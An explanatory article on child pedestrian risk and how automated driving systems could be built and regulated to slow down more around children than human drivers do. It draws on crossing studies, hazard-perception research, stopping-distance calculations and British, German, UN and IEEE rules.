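# How self-driving cars can be made to take more care around children than around adults

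## Why children are a different hazard, and how a self-driving car decides what to do

In a self-driving car, hardware and software do all the driving within conditions the developer sets in advance, such as certain streets or weather. Regulators call this hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS), also known as a self-driving system. The car shares the street with vulnerable road users, meaning people such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no vehicle body around them. Children in this group often do things that an attentive adult would not, and a careful driver allows for this. Whether developers can build the same allowance into software depends partly on engineering and partly on how much extra care people want from it.

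Suppose a teacher is standing at the kerb on a street with a 25 mph limit, with ten children in a line behind her. Cars are parked along both sides of the street. An approaching driver can see the teacher and the first few children, but a parked car hides some of the others. Although nobody has stepped into the road, a careful driver slows down, and might well not do so for eleven adults waiting in the same place.

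### What children do differently

The most obvious difference is height. A six-year-old is about 1.15 metres tall and the roof of an ordinary saloon car is about 1.45 metres high, so a parked car that leaves an adult's head and shoulders in view can hide the child completely. Engineers call it occlusion when an object blocks the sensors' view of whatever is behind it.

Children are also worse at crossing. The clearest figures come from a simulator experiment described in the University of Iowa's *New research shows perceptual judgment, motor skills not fully developed* (2017). Children aged 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14, and a group of adults, each crossed a virtual lane about nine feet wide 20 times. Cars came along it at 25 mph, with gaps of two to five seconds between them. The virtual cars hit six-year-olds on 8% of crossings, eight-year-olds on 6%, ten-year-olds on 5% and twelve-year-olds on 2%.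 They hit nobody aged 14 or over. There were about 2,000 crossings in total, which means roughly 100 people and perhaps 17 in each age group, so the general decline is more reliable than the difference between any one age and the next. The virtual cars also never gave way, while many real drivers do slow down, so the 8% doesn't predict how often cars hit six-year-olds on real streets.

The six-year-olds crossed as quickly as the adults, so walking speed does not explain their collisions. *Changes in perception–action tuning over long time scales* (O'Neal, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), the research paper behind the Iowa announcement, traces the collisions to which gaps the children chose and when they stepped off. Younger children accepted more of the small gaps and fewer of the large ones, and they stepped off later once the car in front of the gap had passed. A car at 25 mph covers about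 11 metres every second, so half a second of hesitation at the kerb brings the next car 5.6 metres closer. The twelve-year-olds still stepped off late, but they chose larger gaps than any other group, including adults, and had as much time to spare as the adults.

The late start is the less certain of the two findings. In *Children's perception of gap affordances*, Plumert, Kearney and Cremer found that children on bicycles chose the same gaps as adults but set off later. However, that work comes from the same Iowa group. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* reports no such delay. Children entered the gap 0.52 seconds behind the lead car and adults 0.59 seconds behind it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only older adults were slower, at 0.93 seconds. That experiment had 47 participants and treated the children as a single group,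 so averaging could have hidden a delay that occurs only in the youngest. A designer would be unwise to rely on any particular figure for the delay.

A pedestrian can tell that a car is coming by the growth of its image, but this growth makes speed hard to judge. For a car of width S, travelling at speed v and due to arrive in t seconds, the image grows at a rate of roughly S/(v·t²). If two cars of the same width are due to arrive in the same time, the faster one is further away and its image grows more slowly, so it looks more nearly stationary. The geometry is the same for everyone, but Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, list speed, distance and acceleration among the things that even an older child may misjudge.

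Young children look worse still when near misses are counted as well as collisions. Morgan, Stager and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Parent and Child Perceptions About Pediatric Pedestrian Safety Skills*, had 497 children aged seven and eight cross a virtual two-lane street 21 times each, in traffic moving at 25, 30 and 35 mph. They counted a crossing as unsafe if a car hit the child or came within one second of doing so. On average, 25.7% of crossings were unsafe, while the standard for adult competence, based on earlier work with more than 300 adults, is under 5%. The 25.7% needs some caution, because it is inconsistent with the paper's separate averages for girls and boys, about 16% and 14%. All but one of the children whose training the researchers followed reached the adult standard within 25 sessions. Two eight-year-olds at the same kerb may therefore differ widely in skill,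 and a passing car has no way of telling which is the more skilled.

Young children can also be impulsive. Morgan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which seven- to nine-year-olds crossed quickly and on the spur of the moment. The children gave approaching vehicles as their reason for waiting or going, and took little account of other hazards. In *Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations*, people watched films of roads and pressed a button whenever they would have crossed. Children aged five to ten pressed it more often than adults did, while those aged 11 to 15 behaved much like the adults. The differences were modest.

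Swedler and colleagues studied dart-outs in police-reported American crashes from 2016 to 2020. In a dart-out, a pedestrian suddenly runs into the road, often from behind an obstacle, which gives a driver less warning than any other kind of pedestrian crash. Dart-outs made up 43% of pedestrian injuries among children under ten, 19% at ages 10 to 19, 8% among adults in their twenties and 7% among those in their thirties. Children had fewer pedestrian injuries per head than adults, probably in part because adults keep small children away from traffic or hold their hands. But the percentages imply that children under ten had more dart-out injuries than adults in their twenties, about 8,300 compared with 5,900, even though those adults had more than three times as many pedestrian injuries overall.

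### Noticing the hazard before it happens

The careful driver who sees the teacher and her line is using what psychologists call hazard perception. The review *Hazard Perception in Driving* defines it as the ability to anticipate potentially dangerous situations on the road ahead, and reports that people's scores on tests of it correlate with their past and future crashes.

Hazard perception is usually tested with video clips. Every learner driver in Britain takes such a test. The government's *Hazard perception test* has 14 clips of everyday road scenes, and the candidate clicks a mouse on seeing a "developing hazard", something that would make a driver change speed or direction. Each hazard earns up to five points, with more for an earlier click. One clip contains two hazards, so the maximum is 75, and *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover* gives the pass mark as 44. Research versions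 measure response time directly. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* (Mieran, Hill and colleagues, 2025) used clips of real traffic filmed from the driver's position. Participants clicked on the road user about to cause trouble, and their average response time was their score. Many of the clips came from an earlier test whose scores had predicted how often people brake heavily in everyday driving.

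Experience makes a large difference to these times. In *The neural basis of hazard perception differences between novice and experienced drivers*, novices took 3.58 seconds on average to respond and experienced drivers took 1.32. At 25 mph, a car travels about 25 metres in the extra time. Eyesight does not seem to explain the difference. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, many studies found that young novices spot a hazard about as soon as experienced drivers do, and other studies found that novices are slower to act once they have spotted it; how dangerous a driver judges the hazard to be has more influence on the response. The same could be true of a self-driving system, which might detect all ten children and still do nothing in response.

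The British definition is awkward to apply to software because it defines a hazard by what would cause a driver to act. Its official example is a parked car, which becomes a hazard only when its indicator flashes and it starts to move away. By analogy, the waiting line would become a hazard only when a child steps out, yet it already is one if a careful driver would slow at the sight of it. This circularity does no harm when testing human drivers, because examiners and learners share a rough sense of what calls for slowing, but somebody has to give software that sense.

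A driver or self-driving system can respond in two ways. Anticipatory slowing means reducing speed because someone might enter the road. Emergency braking means braking hard after someone has entered the car's path or is clearly entering it. The tests reward anticipatory slowing. In *Effects of Sleep Deprivation and Hazard Types on the Visual Search Patterns*, for instance, the scoring window for each clip opens when the hazard begins to emerge and closes when braking or swerving could no longer prevent a collision.

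### Why approach speed matters so much

How early that last moment comes depends on the distance a car needs to stop:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the approach speed, the car's speed at the moment when the person in danger first becomes visible or first moves into the road. The response delay t is the time between the person becoming visible and the brakes taking effect, and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance the car covers before it begins to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Suppose a delay of half a second, which is quick for a human and plausible for a computer, and hard braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared:

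- At 25 mph (11.18 m/s): 11.18 × 0.5 + 11.18²/14 = 5.6 + 8.9 = 14.5 metres.
- At 15 mph (6.71 m/s): 6.71 × 0.5 + 6.71²/14 = 3.4 + 3.2 = 6.6 metres.

Slowing from 25 mph to 15 mph cuts speed by 40% but stopping distance by 55%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If a child runs out from the line ten metres ahead, the car travelling at 15 mph stops with more than three metres to spare. The car travelling at 25 mph has 4.4 metres left when its brakes begin to act, and it reaches the child at about 18 mph.

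A self-driving car needs to anticipate even if its computer reacts quickly, because a quick reaction shortens only the distance the car travels before it starts braking. A car with no response delay would still need 8.9 metres to stop from 25 mph, which is more than the 6.6 metres that one with a half-second delay needs from 15 mph.

Slowing early is a small inconvenience by comparison, since driving 50 metres at 15 mph instead of 25 mph takes three seconds longer. At a comfortable deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 20 metres to slow from 25 mph to 15, so it must recognise the line as a reason to slow at least that far before the stretch where a child might run out.

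### Perception, prediction, planning

A self-driving system typically decides what to do in three steps, which it repeats several times a second. In the first, perception, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply data that software turns into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and velocity. The second step, prediction, estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. The third, planning, compares manoeuvres the car could make, such as holding its speed, easing off or moving over within the lane. It scores each with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for things like collision risk, harsh braking and delay, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Some developers train one large neural network to do most of this at once, which makes the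 steps harder to inspect, but the car still has to find the people, allow for what they may do and choose a speed.

The car could treat children differently at any of the steps. Perception could label the figures behind the teacher as children, where a simpler system would list eleven pedestrians. Prediction could assign a higher probability of suddenly running to a child than to an adult standing just as still. It would also need to account for how the car itself affects what children do. The University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes* (2024) describes an experiment in which nearly 100 children aged 8 to 12 crossed in front of virtual driverless cars. On average, they stepped out 1.5 seconds sooner when a green light on the car came on early than when it came on after the car had stopped. Planning could attach a heavier penalty to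 passing a child at speed, or cap the speed near children regardless of the predicted paths.

The steps depend on one another. If perception reports only "pedestrian", the later steps have little except height to distinguish a child from an adult. If prediction gives the run a probability of one in a thousand and the cost function ignores probabilities that low, even a perfect label does not change what the car does. Perception cannot detect a child whom the parked car hides completely, so the planner can allow for that child only by reasoning about the place, including the parked cars, the visible part of the line and perhaps a nearby school.

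Google said in a 2015 monthly report on its self-driving project, "We teach our cars to drive more cautiously around children," as quoted in *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015). The project later became Waymo, whose car struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. Google's explanation covered all three steps: the sensors detect children, the software allows for them moving less predictably than adults, and the car drives with more care. Google mentioned children darting across the road and disappearing behind parked cars. Around Halloween, the company had children in costume walk around its parked vehicles to give the sensors and software practice at recognising them, according to both Korosec and IBTimes UK's *Google cars taught to drive more carefully around children*.

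That was a sensible exercise for perception, but with the car parked, it could not test whether the car would slow down. The monthly report gave the fleet's size (48 vehicles) and the distance it had driven itself since 2009 (nearly 1.3 million miles). Google published no measurements for children, such as how often the software recognised them or how much a car slowed down when it did.

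## How human drivers behave when children are near the road

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have measured cars as they pass children, and they have mostly found that drivers slow down little or not at all. Google claimed that its self-driving cars drove with more care around children. If human drivers did the same, a developer could record good drivers and copy them.

### Speeds measured at the roadside

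Thompson, Fraser and Howarth (1985), in *Driver behaviour in the presence of child and adult pedestrians*, measured the speed of cars at five junior schools in Nottingham, England. Davis summarises this and similar research in *Speeds of drivers in the presence of child pedestrians*, and reports that the cars' speed did not change significantly when a child was present, but that the cars went significantly faster when an adult was present than when nobody was. It is hard to see why an adult would make drivers speed up, so something else, such as the traffic, may have differed between the two conditions.

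Davis also describes a Swedish study in which the pedestrian's age made no difference to how drivers behaved at marked crossings. Observers in Nottingham found that age had little effect on drivers, and that when a collision threatened, pedestrians seemed to do more than drivers to avoid it. A six-year-old may therefore have to do more than the driver to avoid a collision.

The most useful of the roadside studies, Harré's *Discrepancy between actual and estimated speeds of drivers* (2003), compared how fast drivers went with how fast drivers said they would go. Harré laid speed tubes, which register passing wheels, across a main road in Auckland, New Zealand. Over two 55-minute sessions, the tubes recorded 1,446 speeds under three conditions: no children on the pavement, children playing there with a ball, and children waiting to cross. At another time, 93 drivers who had stopped for petrol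 about 500 metres away filled in a questionnaire on how fast they would go in each case.

| On the pavement | Average measured speed | Average speed drivers said they would choose |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 55.6 km/h | 56.4 km/h |
| Children playing with a ball | 54.3 km/h | 39.3 km/h |
| Children waiting to cross | 52.8 km/h | 34.0 km/h |

Drivers said they would slow by about 22 km/h for children waiting to cross, but cars on the road slowed by only 2.8 km/h, about an eighth as much. For children playing with a ball, the measured difference was 1.3 km/h, which Davis reports was not statistically significant, even though a child may run into the road after a ball. With the half-second delay and hard braking assumed earlier, a car needs 24.8 metres to stop from the speed measured with no children present, 22.7 metres from the speed measured with children waiting, and 11.1 metres from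 the speed drivers said they would choose.

The people questioned at the petrol station may not have been the ones who drove over the tubes, and mentioning children in a question encourages people to give an answer that makes them look good. But when there were no children on the pavement, the average stated and measured speeds were within 1 km/h of each other. Drivers evidently knew roughly how fast people drive on that road, and misjudged it only when they imagined children beside it.

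The average reduction of 2.8 km/h could mean that every driver slowed slightly, or that one in eight slowed by the full 22 km/h and the rest didn't slow at all. Davis also reports that fewer drivers exceeded 60 km/h when children were present, so at least some of the change came from the fastest cars. To imitate the drivers who slowed most, a developer would need the individual speeds and would have to find out whether those drivers slowed for the children or for some other reason.

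### A child and an adult doing the same thing

A driving simulator can show drivers a child and an adult doing exactly the same thing, which is hard to arrange in front of passing cars on a real street, and dangerous if the thing is running into the road. *Young drivers' perception of adult and child pedestrians in potential street-crossing situations* (Ābele, Haustein and Møller, 2018) used one with 65 male students aged 18 to 24, who drove along a simulated Danish street with a 50 km/h limit. When the car was 50 metres away, an adult or a child on the left-hand pavement ran towards a ball on the opposite side of the street, got two metres into the road and stopped short of the driver's path. In one version the driver could see the whole run, and in the other the pedestrian disappeared behind a parked car and came partly into view only as the driver passed it.

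Ābele and colleagues found that the men were driving faster when the pedestrian was a child than when it was an adult, measured two seconds before the car reached the pedestrian. They treated this as the last moment when braking could have prevented a collision. They had expected the men to take more care with the child, by slowing down, moving over or both, but fewer of the men had slowed for the child than for the adult. This difference was clear when the pedestrian was visible throughout (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about seven times in a thousand) and weaker when the parked car hid the run (p = 0.059).

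The pedestrian's age accounted for only about 3% of the variation in speed and about 7% of the variation in the car's position. The men responded to the difference in age by steering, passing farther from the child than from the adult.

Moving over helps a little, because it gives a child farther to run before reaching the car. A child running at 3 metres per second takes only a sixth of a second to cover an extra half-metre. Moving over also doesn't shorten the car's stopping distance, and it may be impossible on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, like the one where the teacher is standing.

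Eye-tracking glasses showed that the men first looked at the child as early as at the adult, so late detection does not explain their speed. Their first look at the child lasted about 30% longer. According to the manuscript, they looked at the adult more often, but the averages it gives are 2.83 looks at the adult and 3.40 at the child. Because the claim and the averages contradict each other, it is safer to draw no conclusion from the number of looks.

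One of several possible reasons why the men did not slow is that they misjudged the child's distance. An older theory holds that drivers judge a pedestrian's distance by apparent size and briefly mistake a child for an adult farther away. A child 1.15 metres tall at 30 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at nearly 46 metres. A driver who made this mistake at 25 mph would think the child was 4.1 seconds away instead of 2.7. Ābele and colleagues doubt that this happened in their experiment, because the parked cars gave the drivers something to compare the child with. A self-driving car that measures distance by lidar would not make this mistake.

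Ābele and colleagues also suggest that drivers may avoid slowing because a child could take it as an invitation to cross. If so, drivers kept up their speed as a precaution, and a self-driving system that slowed would have to allow for the child's reaction. They also suggest, citing Harré, that drivers misjudge their own speed near children. But Harré's drivers were saying at a petrol station how fast they would go, and their answers were accurate for the road without children. Her figures fit better with drivers overrating their own caution than with drivers misreading their speed. The simplest explanation is that young men don't realise how badly children cope with traffic.

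The experiment tested only young men, who tend to be worse at perceiving hazards and to accept more risk, so other drivers might have slowed. Ābele and colleagues analysed only one kind of encounter. Each man met it four times and the pedestrian always stopped short, so the drivers could have learned that braking was unnecessary. The child also wore bright colours while the adult wore grey, so clothing could explain some of the difference that the researchers attribute to age.

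Simulators can give a misleading idea of how often drivers brake and how they feel. In *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021) sent a gym ball a metre across into the path of drivers travelling at 60 km/h. Of the 41 drivers, 28 met the ball on a test track and, some weeks later, in a simulator. The other 13 used only the simulator. Braking was 20% more frequent in the simulator, but drivers' heart rate and breathing showed a stress reaction only in the real car. This matters less when comparing how drivers respond to a child and an adult in the same simulator, provided the distortion is similar for both.

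### Crossings and school zones

Newer studies of real traffic are larger, but they seldom distinguish children from adults. For *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections*, Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023) filmed 3,314 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at 18 junctions without traffic lights in Minnesota. Drivers gave way in 40% of them, with rates ranging from zero at two junctions to 70% at the busiest.

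Drivers gave way more often at junctions closer to a school. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of giving way fell by about 36% with each extra mile from the nearest school. This may not reflect care for schoolchildren, because the cameras ran in the summer of 2021, when most schools are on holiday for much of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that places with many pedestrians may already have better signs, pavements and speed control. The study covered only 18 junctions, and two of them supplied 45% of the encounters, so it is difficult to separate the effect of a school from other features of its street. The researchers recorded whether a pedestrian had a child or pushchair with them, but the final model does not include this.

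Speed was the strongest predictor of whether drivers gave way. The odds of giving way were about 21% lower for each additional mile per hour. Part of this difference must arise because drivers who have already decided to give way slow down near the junction.

*Yielding the Right of The Way* (Demir, Dönmez and colleagues, 2020) recorded children separately at crossings in Ankara, but only eight of the pedestrians in its 1,140 observations were children. Drivers gave way to six of the eight, compared with 48% of young adults. Six out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%, so the difference may not reflect special consideration for children. The paper's abstract says that pedestrian age had a significant relationship with giving way, but its tables show no such relationship.

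Drivers can slow early when they expect to give way. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) analysed 283 drivers approaching a zebra crossing. When there was a pedestrian at the crossing, drivers began to slow about 43 metres before it, at an average speed of 8 metres per second (18 mph). Stopping from that speed over 43 metres takes a deceleration of only 0.74 metres per second squared, about a tenth of hard braking. One reason drivers respond so little to children waiting at an ordinary kerb may be that, unlike at a zebra crossing, they can't tell where the children will enter the road or who should go first.

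Lower speed limits near schools require drivers to slow down where children are likely to be, but drivers often exceed them. *Factors affecting speeding in 40 km/h school zones in New South Wales* (Faulks, Irwin and Chekaluk, 2011) measured traffic covertly and found that 70% of vehicles entered school zones above the limit in the morning and 79% in the afternoon. *Speeding Behaviour in School Zones* (2011) used GPS to follow 147 Sydney motorists for several weeks. All of them exceeded the school zone limit at some point, and they drove 23% of their distance in school zones above it, a larger share than under any other limit except on motorways.

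At least some speeding in school zones is due to forgetfulness. According to *Do motorists really intend to speed in school zones?*, Sydney drivers who had just stopped at a red light exceeded the school-zone limit by an average of 8.3 km/h, compared with 1.8 km/h for those who had not needed to stop. A flashing sign 70 metres after the lights, reminding drivers to check their speed, offset the effect of the interruption. Developers can prevent this lapse in a self-driving car by including the limit and its hours in the car's map, without teaching the car anything about children.

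Evidence from school zones does not show whether drivers respond to the children themselves. *Vision-Based Pedestrian's Crossing Risky Behavior Extraction and Analysis* found that at filmed crossings with a 30 km/h limit, cars were slower at every site when pedestrians were present than when the road was clear. The comparison does not separate children from adults, and it includes cars that slowed because somebody was already crossing.

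### Noticing children and feeling the risk

Some drivers may fail to slow because they do not regard a child on the pavement as a hazard. In *Age, Skill, and Hazard Perception in Driving*, Borowsky, Shinar and Oron-Gilad showed six films of Israeli roads to 21 drivers who had held a licence for less than three months on average, 19 experienced drivers in their twenties, and 16 drivers aged 65 to 72. Participants pressed a button whenever they saw a dangerous situation that called for preventive action. Four of the films contained a planned hazard, such as a roller-skater entering the road. When a threat was immediate, all three groups responded equally fast.

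The groups differed in how often they responded to situations that could have become dangerous but never did, many of which involved junctions or people walking along the kerb. When these situations came after a planned hazard, the novices responded to 9.5% of them, the experienced drivers to 27.4% and the oldest group to 26.3%. The three groups were much closer together when the situations came before the hazard, so the novices' low response rate afterwards may have been partly due to the more dramatic event they had just watched.

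One of the unplanned situations involved children. Only two of the 19 experienced drivers, three of the 16 oldest drivers and none of the 21 novices pressed the button for it. Eye-tracking data indicated that drivers in every group had looked at the visible hazards. One film with 56 viewers is too little evidence to show how drivers in general regard children, but it suggests that recording experienced drivers would not by itself give a developer many examples of anticipatory slowing.

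The surroundings also affect what drivers notice. Borowsky, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2012), in *Drivers' perception of vulnerable road users*, showed people 58 films and found that they identified pedestrians as hazards more often on residential streets than on less populated urban roads outside neighbourhoods, regardless of their driving experience or hazard training. A child on a main road may therefore get less attention than the same child on a residential street. This could be relevant to Harré's result, because her study took place on a main road.

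In *The perception of pedestrians*, elderly drivers took longer than other experienced drivers to spot hazards in films of residential areas, and had difficulty perceiving four of the eight events that involved pedestrians. In *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers*, Crundall (2016) tested whether people could predict what would happen next. The less obvious the clue, the better the test separated novices from experienced drivers. A driver who sees a teacher and the first few children, and concludes that there are more behind a parked car, is making this kind of prediction from a fairly subtle clue.

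Other researchers have tried to measure the feeling of risk directly, usually through skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. In a doctoral thesis, Kinnear found that novices who had driven less than 1,000 miles had anticipatory responses to developing hazards much like those of learners, while novices who had driven farther had responses close to those of experienced drivers. This suggests that drivers acquire the feeling through driving experience.

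An American experiment gave the idea weaker support. For *Skin Conductance Responses of Learner and Licensed Drivers* (2021), Chirles, Ehsani and colleagues showed 30 films of a developing hazard and 30 of routine driving to 38 people aged 16 to 20. Licensed drivers had a skin response in 34.6% of the hazard films and learners in 24.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). More worryingly, hazard films did not reliably produce more responses than routine ones (29.1% and 24.1% on average). If the measure barely distinguishes a hazard from an ordinary street, a developer cannot use it to decide how dangerous a particular group of children looks to a driver.

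Heart rate is also hard to interpret. Kerautret, Dabic and Navarro (2023), in *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving*, warned 36 drivers in a simulator that a hazard was coming, then sent a car towards them on the wrong side of the road. The warning slowed their hearts, and they reduced speed before the hazard appeared. The oncoming car raised their heart rates, but less if they had received the warning. A low heart rate may therefore mean either that a driver has anticipated a danger or that they have noticed nothing. The experiment also used an explicit warning on a phone, whereas drivers who see children at the kerb have to interpret that cue for themselves.

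### Feeling, doing and what drivers ought to do

A developer who promises that a car will be as careful around children as a human driver could mean the caution that drivers feel or report, the caution they show, or the caution they ought to show. In Auckland, the reported speed for passing waiting children was 34 km/h, while the measured speed was 53 km/h. Speed tubes and questionnaires cannot measure how careful drivers ought to be.

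A safe speed depends on where a child might emerge, how likely that is, and how much risk people are willing to accept. Suppose a car must be able to stop if a child runs out ten metres ahead. With a half-second delay and hard braking, it can travel at no more than about 32 km/h (20 mph), so the speed that Auckland drivers claimed would come close to meeting the requirement. If the child could appear only five metres ahead, the limit falls to about 20 km/h, and the claimed speed is far too fast. The law can set another standard, but drivers may ignore that too. *Yield Decisions And Perceived Right Of Way At Junctions* (2026) cites observations in London where only 31% of drivers turning from a main road followed the Highway Code's rule on giving way to pedestrians at junctions.

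The evidence a developer should collect depends on how the car is meant to behave. A system that learned only to imitate recordings of ordinary traffic would copy the caution of the drivers in them and, judging by the roadside evidence, would barely slow for children. Selecting recordings of careful drivers could help, but the developer would first need to define "careful" without relying on the recordings.

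Drivers' reports are a poor guide to how they drive, but they are some evidence of what drivers think is right. The drivers at the petrol station apparently thought it reasonable to slow by 22 km/h for children waiting to cross, which suggests that the public might accept a self-driving car that did the same. Engineers would still need to know how people actually drive, because the driver behind that car would probably expect it to slow by about 3 km/h.

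## Writing down how much caution is required

A developer who wants a car to slow down for children more than ordinary drivers do has to specify how much more. If the requirement is only "take more care near children", a tester cannot tell whether a car that passed a child at 18 mph met it. A testable requirement has to state when it applies, what to measure, where to measure it and which values are acceptable. Traffic law contains few of these values.

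### What the law asks of human drivers

Germany imposes a very strict duty on drivers around children, older people and people in need of help. Section 3(2a) of its road traffic regulations, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), requires drivers to behave so that danger to these groups "is excluded", in particular by reducing speed and being ready to brake. The rule sets no specific speed. It is stricter than a duty to avoid collisions, since a near miss is also a danger.

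No moving car could comply with this requirement if it were taken literally. Suppose a car passes a row of parked cars with 1.5 metres to spare, and a child runs out between two of them at 3 metres per second. The child reaches the car's path in half a second, which is also the response delay assumed earlier, so the car has not yet begun to brake. At 10 mph, the car can stop if the child appears more than 3.7 metres ahead. If the child appears less than 2.2 metres ahead, the front has already passed and the child runs into the car's side. Between those distances, the front can hit the child. This range is nearly 1.5 metres long at 10 mph and 8.9 metres long at 25 mph. Slowing down shortens it, but only stopping removes it, so a designer has to decide how small a danger counts as excluded.

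The German regulations also forbid obstructing traffic by driving slowly without good reason. Children at the kerb are surely a good reason, but a developer cannot satisfy both rules by making the car crawl everywhere, because an empty pavement does not justify it.

A draft amendment in the records of the Austrian Parliament bases the same duty on what road users may expect of others. They may normally trust other people to follow the rules, but not people they must assume to be children. Drivers must slow down around children and be ready to brake, so as to exclude danger. This is easier to put into software than the German wording, because it concerns prediction. The car may assume that an adult at the kerb will wait for it to pass, but not that a child will.

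Britain's Highway Code deals with children in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*. Rule 205 warns that children may step out unexpectedly and says drivers should travel at "a speed suitable for the conditions". Under rule 206, drivers should go slowly past parked vehicles, especially ice cream vans. Under rule 208, they should drive slowly near schools, and "very slowly" where an amber light flashes below the school sign. None of these rules gives a figure or states an outcome that drivers must achieve, although the Code does give figures for passing a horse, a maximum of 10 mph and at least 2 metres of space. The one absolute duty concerning children is in rule 210, under which drivers must stop when a school crossing patrol shows a "Stop for children" sign. This duty does not apply to the teacher at the kerb, who has no such sign.

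American school-zone limits specify a speed, commonly between 15 and 25 mph, but not how ready a car must be to react or what outcome it must achieve. Many of the signs carry a plate reading "When children are present", so a self-driving car may have to detect children to know the speed limit. Its developer must also decide whether a child behind a playground fence is "present". Keeping to the lower limit throughout school hours would be simpler and would add a few seconds per trip. However, these limits do not protect a class waiting outside a museum two miles from its school.

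### What the rules for self-driving systems add

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which contains a draft of the statement, the Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

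The department published the draft on 17 June 2026, and the consultation has since closed. As of October 2026, the principles are still a proposal. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the department will analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, put forward three possible standards for self-driving cars. The first was to drive like a "careful and competent" human driver. The second was to match a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. This would have done little for children, because a driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits a child running out from behind a van may not be at fault. The third was to be safer overall than the average driver, which a car could achieve by avoiding collisions on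 main roads while treating children no better than human drivers do. Only the first standard covers how the car drives before anything goes wrong.

The draft mentions children in its seventh principle, which covers how a self-driving vehicle treats the people around it. The vehicle should not endanger anyone on the road, and the most vulnerable people matter most. Children are one of several groups that it should be "considerate around". Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard itself. They have a point, since a tester cannot measure consideration. The first and third principles may matter more for children. Under the first, a vehicle should follow the Highway Code, which includes rules on children and schools. Under the third, it should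 predict and respond to hazards "proactively", which comes close to requiring it to slow down in anticipation.

Under the tenth principle, a developer may use human driving as a comparison only if the drivers are sufficiently representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and follow traffic rules. Leaving out drunk and distracted drivers would not solve the problem in Auckland, because there is no reason to think that most of the drivers who barely slowed there were drunk or distracted. It might help to exclude drivers who break traffic rules, provided the rules include the Highway Code's advice to drive slowly near schools and parked vehicles. But somebody would first have to decide what speed counts as "slowly".

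The Act would allow a standard higher than careful and competent, and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted one. The Department for Transport decided against it, arguing that nobody has defined a higher standard and that extra demands could delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. One respondent also feared that human drivers would become more aggressive around an overcautious car. The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small to show whether they have met it. There would be even less data for a target specific to children, because they are involved in only some of those collisions.

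An authority can make the standard more concrete without giving a number. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering whether to define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An experienced examiner could then sit in the car and judge whether it approached the teacher's line properly. But two examiners might disagree about whether 15 mph is appropriate, and a developer cannot consult an examiner each time the software changes.

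The main international development is a regulation on automated driving systems that the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and the British government expected it to come into force in early 2027. The Department for Transport quotes a passage that requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", so a manufacturer faces much the same standard in Britain as under the UN rules.

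A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, is meant for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes several duties from the draft. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. None of the quoted duties mentions children, and the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Each country decides whether to adopt the text, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't write it into its regulations.

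The UN rules let the manufacturer set the numbers. In an explanation reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative says the drafts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of cars on the road, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could therefore write its own requirement for children and defend it to the authorities, or write none and argue that its general pedestrian requirement is enough. More detail may follow, because the experts who drafted the rules are also preparing guidance on how to interpret them (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments.

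IEEE 2846, a technical standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, covers only what a self-driving system must assume about the behaviour of other road users, such as how fast a pedestrian might move or how hard the car in front might brake. It lists the kinds of assumption required but does not set their values, so the developer decides whether to use different values for children and adults.

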